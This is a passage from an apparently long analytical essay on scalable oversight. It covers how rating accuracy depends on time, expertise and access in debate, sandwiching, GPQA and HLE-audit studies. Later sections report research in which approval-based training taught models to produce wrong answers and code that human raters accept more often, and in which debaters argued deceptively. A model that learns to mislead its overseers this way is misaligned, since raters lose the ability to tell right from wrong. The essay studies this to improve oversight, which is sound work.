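accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) / 2 = 50% + *c* / 2.

A rater covers 5% of the story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120 seconds, so doubling the time limit raises accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%. If a question depends on two separate passages, the chance that the rater has read both is about *c*², where *c* is the fraction of the story covered, so accuracy rises even more slowly at first.

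| Reading time | Share of story read | Accuracy, one passage needed | Accuracy, two passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| 120 seconds | 10% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 5 minutes | 25% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 20 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On this model, an experiment could find no improvement between one-minute and two-minute limits even if raters would be perfectly accurate at 20 minutes. Detecting a rise of 2.5 percentage points from about 68% would require about 5,500 independent verdicts under each limit, which is probably more than the pilot had for any condition in a single round.

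Real raters did much better than the model predicts. It predicts a score of 54% in 90 seconds, but raters with the story alone scored about 68%. In QuALITY's four-option format, it predicts about 27% after 40 seconds of reading, but the actual score was 48.2%.

Keyword search is one reason the curve can start well above 50% and still be flat between one minute and two. A rater who searches for a character's name can jump straight to the relevant page, and successful searches are usually quick. Raters then spend the second minute reading slowly.

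People can also guess from the wording of the options. Pang and colleagues trained a language model on such questions without the articles, and it chose the right one of four options 43.3% of the time, only five points below the hurried raters. Guessing is harder when a study keeps only the most tempting wrong option, but in a later experiment, people who saw just the question and two options still scored 60%.

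The pay gave raters little reason to use a longer limit. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. In the model, another minute of reading adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is worth one cent in expected pay. Moving on to a new question was worth about 42 cents. To earn more, raters should have searched the text, chosen an answer and moved on, and most submitted before the 90-second limit.

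### Five minutes, with the option to abstain

The same group then gave raters more time and let the two sides answer each other in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotations. The researchers hired 32 freelancers as raters and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They also used the pilot to set the time limit, which few rating studies do. Three quarters of the good raters' verdicts had taken at most 101 seconds with the opening arguments, and at most 195 seconds once they could open the story. These times add up to nearly five minutes, so the researchers set a five-minute limit for each verdict.

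Raters saw the story and snippets, with or without the arguments, and could abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues then raised that threshold to 75%, because raters were abstaining less than expected. These are the verdicts raters gave before they saw any counter-arguments:

| Bonus scheme | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
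|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Abstain below 60% | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Abstain below 75% | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Abstain below 75% | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

Arguments made no significant difference to raters' accuracy under either scheme. Counter-arguments did not change this. Under the first scheme, raters were correct 72.2% of the time after reading counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% for raters who never saw arguments.

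The second scheme nearly tripled abstentions among raters without arguments, but it reduced correct verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and wrong ones by only 3.4. On the questions these raters chose to answer, accuracy rose only from 81% to 82%. For raters with arguments, it rose from 78% to 82%. The comparison is rough because the bonuses changed partway through the study, but it suggests raters were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong.

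Excluding abstentions, raters with snippets and up to five minutes were right 81% of the time, compared with about 73% for raters with snippets and 90 seconds. The whole difference can't be attributed to time, because the five-minute raters were the best half of a group that the researchers had already screened, and they could skip questions they found difficult.

### Debates with the story hidden

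In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), raters could not read the story at all. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read the whole story. Raters saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Raters could ask questions, had no time limit and could end the debate when they liked, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

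Raters chose the right one of two answers in 84% of the debates. Michael and colleagues also ran "consultancies", in which a rater questions one expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Accuracy there was 74%, and the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong gold labels.

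Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average. In the reading model, a rater who reads the first 3.5% of a story scores less than 52%. A typical transcript was about 1,000 words long and took four minutes to read. A rater who spent those four minutes reading the story itself would score 60%. Someone who already knows the story and picks out the right lines therefore greatly raises the evidence rate.

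Raters with unlimited time sometimes stopped too early. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could reply. If one more round had corrected all of those verdicts, accuracy would have been about 89%.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. Raters read three-round transcripts of at most 900 words and again never saw the story. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Those who saw only the question and the two options were right 60% of the time, though on just 24 questions. Raters had four weeks to judge 47 questions each. Over the whole project, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts in more than a thousand hours, an average of over nine minutes per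 verdict, which is more than twice as long as it takes to read 900 words.

### Time, access or debater skill

| Experiment | What raters could read | Time | Without arguments | With arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story and snippets | 90 seconds | about 73% | about 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story and snippets | 5 minutes | 75% (8% abstained) | 73% (7% abstained) |
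| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | No limit | not tested | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | Weeks per batch | 60% (question only) | 88% |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and the earlier experiments did not. First, their debates could always go another round, which discourages lying. Second, their raters could ask questions. Third, their raters could not open the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. Khan and colleagues' results weaken the case for the first two. In that study, debates always stopped after three rounds, and raters who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as raters who only read a finished transcript.

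Access to the story explains much of the contrast. Arguments have more room to improve on the score of a group that sees only the question and gets 60% than on that of a group that has the story and well-chosen snippets and already gets 75%. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues used models as judges and gave them the same information as the debaters, debate lowered accuracy on most of the ten benchmarks they tried.

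But access to the story cannot explain why raters without it were more accurate than raters with it. Hiding a text removes information, so it could help only by keeping people from wasting time on fruitless searches. That is plausible at 90 seconds and much less so at five minutes.

Lack of time is probably not the main reason the arguments didn't help raters in the two-turn pilot. The better raters typically needed 73 seconds for the opening arguments and 56 for the counter-arguments, well within the five-minute limit. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation in the 90-second experiment, where raters could hardly have read everything on the screen.

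The remaining factor is the quality of the debates, for which there is some direct evidence. Human raters became less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. In their main test, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that raters got wrong. Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the wrong judgments in their study to unused evidence. In the two-turn study, the 2022 writers earned 75 cents for each rater they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 20 cents for a right one, because arguing for a wrong answer is harder. This may have made their deceptive arguments unusually good.

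I think access to the story explains most of the difference in measured benefit, and debater skill explains a good part of the difference in final accuracy, but nobody has separated the two effects. The raters also differed, and the two later studies used harder questions. A clean test would show the same debates to randomly chosen raters, with and without the story, under limits of 90 seconds, five minutes and half an hour.

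In all four experiments, much of the help seems to have come from quotations. In the 90-second study, only the snippets helped. Of the raters who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% reported relying mostly on quotations, and model judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This limits how far the results apply to other tasks, because a single quoted line can settle a question about a story but can't show that a long proof or a business plan is sound.

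The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. Both later studies set debate against a consultant who is wrong half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead used open consultancy, in which a person simply talks to the model under evaluation. Its authors knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges beat open consultancy with a modern frontier model. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported that human judges improved from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, in a set-up that guarded against their already knowing the answer. That is a real gain, but it leaves far more errors than the debates about stories did. (Other researchers have reused QuALITY to test a chat assistant under a five-minute limit, and to test whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing.)

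### How reading time grows with length

The time people spend on a text does not grow in proportion to its length, as it would if they read every word. *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence from relevance judging. Smucker and colleagues found that people took about 10 seconds over a document of 100 words and about 25 seconds over one of 1,000. Two other studies found no significant correlation between length and time.

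At 250 words a minute, a person can read 42 words in 10 seconds and 104 in 25. So even in the study where people spent more time on longer documents, the share they could have read properly fell from about 42% to about 10%. Extending the trend in time spent to 5,000 words gives 47 seconds if the curve keeps flattening and 92 seconds if it is treated as a straight line. The raters in the 90-second experiment chose to spend 54 to 69 seconds, which suggests that people spend about a minute on a long text even when a good answer would take twenty minutes.

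Skimming is often a sensible way to judge whether a document is on topic, but it is riskier when a rater has to find a flaw. If one sentence in an answer is wrong, a rater who reads a random 42% of a short answer will miss the flaw 58% of the time, and a rater who reads a random 10% of a long answer will miss it 90% of the time.

The effect of length is easiest to see in people who can't skim. Roy and colleagues had 49 people judge passages of 12 to 151 words. Some read the passages on a screen, and others listened to recordings. The two groups were equally accurate overall, but on passages of more than 120 words the listeners took almost twice as long as the readers.

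In theory, a good debate can keep a judge's reading time from growing in proportion to the length of the text. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem a debate can decide, the number of steps the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size therefore adds a fixed number of steps, whereas it doubles the time needed to read everything. The theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Michael and colleagues' debaters were students with a story in front of them. They used only 3.5% of the text, but their raters were still wrong in 16% of cases.

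## Specialised questions and the limits of extra time

More time would have prevented most of the errors that hurried readers made on QuALITY, but other errors would occur even with a much longer time limit. A rater could study a proof, a diagnosis or a recipe for making a drug for a whole day and still have no idea whether it was right.

### A time gap and an expertise gap

Suppose two raters have five minutes each. One is checking an answer about a 5,000-word story and has time to read only a quarter of it. The other is checking the claim that adding hydrogen bromide to propene gives mainly 2-bromopropane, but has never studied chemistry. With an hour each, the first rater could finish the story and check the answer, but the second would still be guessing, because rereading the claim would not give them the chemistry they need to judge it.

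The reader had a time gap, meaning that more time would have been enough, given what they already knew and had at hand. The non-chemist has an expertise gap. With their present knowledge and no library, they gain no evidence by working longer, so no amount of time would be enough.

Then give the non-chemist a library and a month. An introductory textbook explains which carbon atom the bromine usually attaches to, and the claim turns out to be correct. The library has turned the expertise gap into a time gap, though a very long one. If learning the field takes *L* hours and each item then takes *t* hours to check,

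time for *n* items = *L* + *nt*.

Suppose a rater needs a working month of 150 hours to learn a field, then five minutes to rate each item. Rating a single item would take about 150 hours in total. Averaged over 1,000 items in the same field, the time falls to 14 minutes per item, but over 25 items it is still about six hours. Whether an item counts as specialised therefore depends partly on how many similar items the rater will see.

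An experiment with limits of 3 and 60 minutes would not detect the non-chemist's improvement, because the textbook begins to help only long after 60 minutes.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to study expertise gaps while experts are still available to check the results. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model more capable than they are, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then judge how well the non-experts did.

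One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model was trained on much medical research, along with debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. A method that worked would be a candidate for supervising models with more knowledge than any available expert.

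Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their non-experts could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing gold labels replaced the experts. They hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. Surge paid at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers, so these raters had less reason to rush than crowd workers paid by the item.

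One task was QuALITY with its original four answer options. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and raters had five minutes per question. The assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters, was given the whole story. The other task was MMLU, a set of four-option questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Raters had no time limit on MMLU, but those working alone could not use the web or any other source.

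Each rater answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone, seeing the correct answer after each question. This feedback departs from real sandwiching, in which non-experts have to work out for themselves which methods are reliable. The feedback probably taught the raters little, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

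| | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, direct answer | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Raters with assistant | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Estimate for experts | 93.5% | 90.0% |

On each task, raters with the assistant scored higher than either the assistant alone or raters without it, and pooling their votes raised the assisted scores further. Measured against rough estimates of expert accuracy, assistance closed 63% of the gap between unassisted raters and experts on QuALITY and 55% on MMLU. The QuALITY estimate, 93.5%, is the accuracy of the majority vote of unhurried readers on other QuALITY questions. The MMLU estimate, 90%, is what MMLU's creators supposed a committee of experts would score. With so few raters and questions, the difference between the 28-point gain on QuALITY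 and the 18-point gain on MMLU could also be due to chance.

### Two raters who were too good

These figures leave out one person from each task. Working alone, one QuALITY rater scored 89%, against an average of 49% for the other four, and one MMLU rater scored 84%, against 57%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they beat the model's best result and so did not count as the non-experts that sandwiching requires. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two raters, they judged one to be unusually good at speed-reading and the other at trivia.

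Reading a 5,000-word story in five minutes requires a speed of 1,000 words a minute, about four times the usual speed. The simple reading model, adapted to four options, gives an accuracy of 25% + 75% × *c*, where *c* is the share of the story read. At 250 words a minute, a rater would read a quarter of the story and should score 44%, not far below what the four ordinary raters scored. To score 89%, a rater would have to read 85% of the story, which takes 850 words a minute, though skilful searching would reduce the reading needed.

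The same time limit was far too short for four people but nearly long enough for a fifth, and the MMLU questions were also much harder for some raters than for others.

Another 25 minutes per question would probably bring the other QuALITY raters level with the speed-reader, since it would let them finish the story. The other MMLU raters were 27 points behind the MMLU outlier even though they could already take as long as they wanted. Bowman and colleagues do not report how long those raters spent, so some may have stopped early, but more time would probably not have helped them much because they had no source to consult.

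Leaving out the strongest raters also makes assistance look more useful than it would be for a typical group of recruits, because people who already do well have less to gain. With those two raters included, average unaided accuracy would have been 57% on QuALITY and 63% on MMLU.

### Whether a clock can stand in for ignorance

A time limit lets researchers create a gap between raters and experts without recruiting specialists, because ordinary readers without the limit can serve as the experts. On MMLU the gap was real, since the raters did not know the law or sociology in the questions. Results from time-limited raters are useful for specialised questions only if raters cope with both gaps in similar ways, and the raters' notes and transcripts suggest that they did not.

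On QuALITY, raters asked the assistant for quotations and searched the story to check whether they were real. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led them to the right page. They could then judge the passage themselves, because they had lacked time rather than understanding.

MMLU raters had no text to search, so they looked for contradictions, for example by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and resetting the assistant in between. They averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets per question, compared with 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets on QuALITY. Checking for contradictions can reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it makes the same mistake every time.

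One MMLU question asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian. The assistant ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle for productivity in one conversation and last in another. A careful rater could have noticed the conflict, but neither ranking was correct, and the rater chose "democratic". More questions of the same kind would probably not have helped, though a psychology textbook might have settled the matter in minutes.

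The raters' confidence shows the same contrast. On QuALITY, assistance raised average confidence from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy of 77%. On MMLU, it raised confidence from 54% to 80%, above their actual accuracy of 75%. Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With assistance, it fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY and rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. The samples are small, but this is what one would expect if raters could verify the assistant's help on QuALITY and mostly had to trust it on MMLU. A researcher who had tested only QuALITY, where the gap was artificial, would have concluded that assistance makes raters better at knowing when they are right.

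The time limit also restricted how raters could use the assistant. Bowman and colleagues suspect that lack of time is why QuALITY raters seldom asked about the options one by one. A longer limit would therefore have raised both the unaided and the assisted scores, and the measured benefit of assistance could have risen or fallen.

Time-limited experiments are probably a good guide to tasks where a model can point to evidence the rater can judge, but they are much less informative about tasks where the rater would not understand the evidence even after finding it.

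### Half an hour and the whole web

The MMLU raters had time but no reference material. Rein and colleagues gave people both when they built GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Highly skilled non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

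Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. After the usual correction for guessing, the non-experts knew the answer to 12% of the questions and the experts to 53%. So half an hour with a search engine is far less effective than specialist training, at least on questions designed to resist searching.

GPQA does not show how the non-experts would have done with even more time, because an average at one session length is compatible with very different curves of accuracy over time. Assuming they started from pure guessing and all the questions were alike, they would match the experts' 65% after about two and a quarter hours per question if their knowledge grew in proportion to time. If their sensitivity grew with the square root of time, as in the accumulation model, they would need between seven and eight hours per question, or some 3,400 hours for the whole set. If they had already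 found everything that searching could give them, they would never reach 65%.

The experts scored low enough to raise doubts about the gold labels. If some labels are wrong, both groups lost marks for correct answers.

Many AI developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those validators therefore score 100% on it, so Diamond is useful for testing models but not for measuring the gap between experts and non-experts.

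### Specialists with a few minutes

The people who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had the opposite problem to GPQA's non-experts. They had graduate degrees in their fields but were expected to spend only a few minutes on each question. HLE is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. (At that level, MMLU no longer works for sandwiching, since the models have caught up with the supposed committee of experts.)

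*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, describes how the organisers chose the questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. The submission system first put each question to several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human review.

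The preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) said that reviewers did not have to verify a solution's full accuracy if doing so would take more than five minutes. The instructions suggested three to five minutes per question. The *Nature* version does not mention five minutes, but it still says that reviewers were not expected to check solutions in full, because so many of the questions were advanced and specialised. Reviewers concentrated on whether each question followed the guidelines.

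The rule is understandable given the time involved. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours for a single round of review, and half an hour on each would have taken 6,500. But the filter had made careful checking more important than usual. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that models almost never gave the same wrong answer as the key. About 2,100 of those questions would pass, making up 16% of the 13,000 that remained. A review that did not check the answers would leave that share roughly unchanged.

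Later audits found errors on about this scale:

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE organisers | Samples from the whole set | Disagreement that survived discussion | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Conflict with published research | about 29% |
| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several experts' reviews | about 18% |
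| HLE organisers | Same subset | One dissenting expert | 25% |

For the general audit, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve sampled questions in full. They passed any suspected errors between the students, the question's author and themselves until everyone agreed. They ran the audit twice, with 200 questions each time according to the *Nature* version, and removed or revised doubtful questions between the two rounds.

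FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and its own software to check answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links FutureHouse's findings to the few minutes that HLE's reviewers had spent on each question. One disputed question asked how long a single-dose glass ampule of medicine may be used after opening in a sterile environment. HLE's answer was one hour, but FutureHouse read the official standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampules to be used at once. A pharmacist could check this, but perhaps not in five minutes. Someone without the training might find slides that seem to support the one-hour answer and stop there.

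Much of the difference between 18% and 29% seems to come from the counting rule. When the organisers let a single objection count, their figure rose to 25%. They defend the stricter rule by citing cases in which one reviewer knew of evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer the others doubted. An auditor who doesn't know that paper may wrongly reject the answer, so gaps in expertise cause errors in audits too. But the organisers had an interest in a low figure, and an author who takes part in the discussion may defend a bad question. The true share in biology and chemistry probably lies between the two estimates.

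Some HLE questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which the organisers admit is often hard to confirm from the literature. Even a month with access to a library might not be enough to check those questions. HLE also has at most about 25 questions per subject on average, so a reviewer who learned a new field would have few questions to apply that knowledge to.

### Correcting the exam

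*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most thorough attempt to repair HLE. The team had specialists examine every question, answer and worked solution, and compared the answers with eight attempts each from several leading models. In-house experts made the final decisions. When a question seemed flawed but fixable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a repair, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

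Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed unchanged, 1,143 (46%) needed revision, and 689 (28%) remained uncertain. The revisions covered unclear wording and faulty worked solutions as well as wrong answers, so 46% is not an estimate of how many answers were wrong. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected set. On questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, they scored 30 to 40 points higher.

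Those gains may be slightly overestimated. Zhai and colleagues used models to help decide which questions were sound, and a correct question is more likely to look suspicious if models consistently get it wrong. But human experts made the final decisions, and the gains were largest where errors in the original would be expected to produce them.

The 689 uncertain questions are the most informative about the limits of extra time. Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain if, for example, experts still disagreed about it, or if settling it would take unusual assumptions, an outside authority or knowledge their reviewers lacked. They labelled each question with the kind of specialist it needs. They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so some questions are uncertain because they belong to other fields, where correctness is harder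 to establish. For many of these questions, finding a different reviewer would probably help more than giving the same reviewers another hour.

### Telling the two gaps apart

Similar people did well on QuALITY without a time limit, so lack of time accounts for most of the errors on the timed version. Lack of knowledge is the more likely cause of errors on MMLU, where raters had no time limit and one well-informed person still did far better than the rest. It is also the main cause on GPQA for sessions of about half an hour.

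The evidence from HLE is harder to interpret. The students who audited it were generally less qualified than the original reviewers, yet they found errors the reviewers had missed by solving questions in full. This suggests that the reviewers accepted some flawed questions because they lacked time. But the students could also consult the authors and organisers, and FutureHouse and Alibaba added new specialists and software as well as time. None of the audits shows how many errors the original reviewers would have caught with only the addition of an hour per question.

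An experimenter could separate the causes by randomly assigning the same questions to specialists and non-specialists, with limits of five minutes, an hour and a day. If time is the problem, both groups should improve as the limit grows, whereas if knowledge is the problem, the specialists should improve while the non-specialists stay near chance. If non-specialists begin to improve only at the one-day limit, they are learning the subject as they go. Half of each group should have web access, since a search engine may speed up specialists and mislead non-specialists.

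An easier step would be to ask raters why they are unsure. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, point out that people who supervise AI systems are limited by time and effort as well as by missing expertise. Their tool helps non-experts specify a website, and users can answer "don't know" to a question they don't understand or "don't care" to one that doesn't concern them. Rating forms could similarly let people choose between "I ran out of time" and "I can't judge this". Raters will not always know which is true, and someone who has misunderstood an item may not feel unsure at all. Zhou, Xi and colleagues ran most of their tests with a language model in the role of the non-expert, and its answers may reflect knowledge that a real non-expert lacks, so tests with real people are needed to show how well raters can tell the two reasons apart.

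## Wrong answers that look right

Raters can catch one wrong answer to a question far more often than another. If milk costs 2.19, almost anyone will notice a receipt that lists it at 219.00, but few will notice one that lists it at 2.91. The two receipts are equally long and take the same knowledge to check. The convincingness of a wrong output is how often raters accept it, compared with other wrong outputs for the same question under the same time limit. Convincingness is a source of difficulty separate from length and subject, and it is a property of the answer rather than the question.

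Training on ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers, ten clumsy and ten convincing. Raters accept 10% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the convincing ones, so they accept eight of the 20, a false acceptance rate of 40%. Training then teaches the model to give more answers like the ones raters accepted. If its next wrong answers have the same mix of clumsy and convincing as those eight, equally careful raters will accept 62.5% of them.

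### Before and after training on approval

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading task, 35 freelancers judged answers to two-option questions from QuALITY. They saw the article, the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes. In the programming task, 10 students judged solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. They had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students, and used a trial round to drop those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model.

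Raters judged a small language model's outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each output. The researchers used three training signals. The first was a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, and the second imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing those two tests correlated more strongly with raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and nearly as strongly as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

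| Task and training signal | False acceptance, before → after | All errors, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The false acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question in the reading task has only one wrong option, so both versions chose the same answer and only their arguments differed. The comparison in that task therefore directly measures how convincing the arguments were.

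Training barely changed how often the model was correct, so the other columns show whether the extra approvals went to wrong or correct outputs. Let *a* be the rise in approval that came from wrong outputs and *b* the rise that came from correct ones, both as shares of all outputs. Approval rises by *a* + *b* and rating errors rise by *a* − *b*. For programs, *a* is about 14 points and *b* is about zero. For reading with general preferences, they are about 8 and 1. For verdicts on arguments, *a* is about 11 and *b* is about −5, so raters also approved fewer correct answers. Raters had become worse at telling right from wrong, because if they had only become more willing to approve, they would have approved more correct outputs too.

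An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option task is worse than guessing. With 250 questions the margin of error is at least six points, so the true rate could be only slightly above 50%. Even so, raters who had an article, an argument and three minutes did no better than chance.

### Effort and the time limit

Reduced effort does not explain why the raters did worse. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on those from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the training signal, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

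Extra effort can fail to expose a wrong program when raters write their own tests. One rater was certain that a wrong program was correct, and it had passed all four tests the rater wrote. It passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, so it would have passed four tests drawn at random from the benchmark only about once in 200 tries. People tend to write simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing them. The rater would probably have learned nothing from spending another ten minutes on tests of the same kind. Programs written after training also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found it harder to spot errors by reading the code.

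The reading errors are different because the articles contained the answers. Like the hurried readers in the original QuALITY study, these raters would probably have avoided many of their mistakes if they'd had time to finish the article. But Wen and colleagues had no untimed group, so their study can't show how much the time limit contributed to the errors.

With only one time limit, two explanations also remain possible. The evidence rate may have been negative, or raters may have initially leaned toward acceptance because the argument was fluent, and time ran out while evidence from the article was slowly correcting that lean. In the accumulation model, both can produce 65% false acceptance at three minutes. At twelve minutes, false acceptance would rise to about 78% with a negative evidence rate, but fall to about 21% with an initial lean and a modest positive rate (*v*/*s* = 0.05). Testing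 the same wrong answers at both limits would distinguish the two explanations.

Time does not seem to be the whole problem. Khan and colleagues' raters were told to do their best without a time limit, yet a model trained on their verdicts on arguments still misled people. However, the raters never saw the story, so no amount of time would have let them check it.

### What the training rewarded

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Raters judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less than after training on approval. In the reading task, the models' arguments were often unconvincing, and raters tended to choose "unsure". This supports the claim that errors became more convincing because the reward was flawed, and not simply because the models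 had more training.

Researchers disagree about how typical that flawed reward was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The model in training received only a short opening extract, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the extracts did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model that answered all the answerable questions correctly and guessed on the others would score only about 56%, so the model in training could gain little reward by being correct and more by sounding correct.

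Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. They did not use human raters or retest the other two training signals. They found a milder form of the same fault for programs, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

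Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, since people who rate long texts often can't check them either. That defence is reasonable for a rater with three minutes and a long article, but developers can usually give a reward model the whole text. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, and suggests that the effect is smaller in well-built systems. It does not undermine the comparison between the two sets of wrong answers, which real people judged. If anything, the dispute strengthens the case for giving raters enough time, because the model learned to answer correctly in the repaired version, where the reward model could check its answers.

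No one appears to have repeated the human part of the study with a recent model. The closest later result is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a marketplace setting, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results fit the same pattern, but satisfaction ratings can't show whether people became worse at spotting errors. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) had people check short maths solutions, some of which a model had written to deceive them. Raters had one minute in a pilot and 45 seconds in the main experiment, but the two rounds used different solutions, so they don't show how the extra 15 seconds affected accuracy.

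### Deference to the source

People may also accept a mistake because of who supposedly made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers received a checklist listing four of the five answers as correct, which made the fair mark 8, while others received one listing only one as correct, which made it 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

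| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

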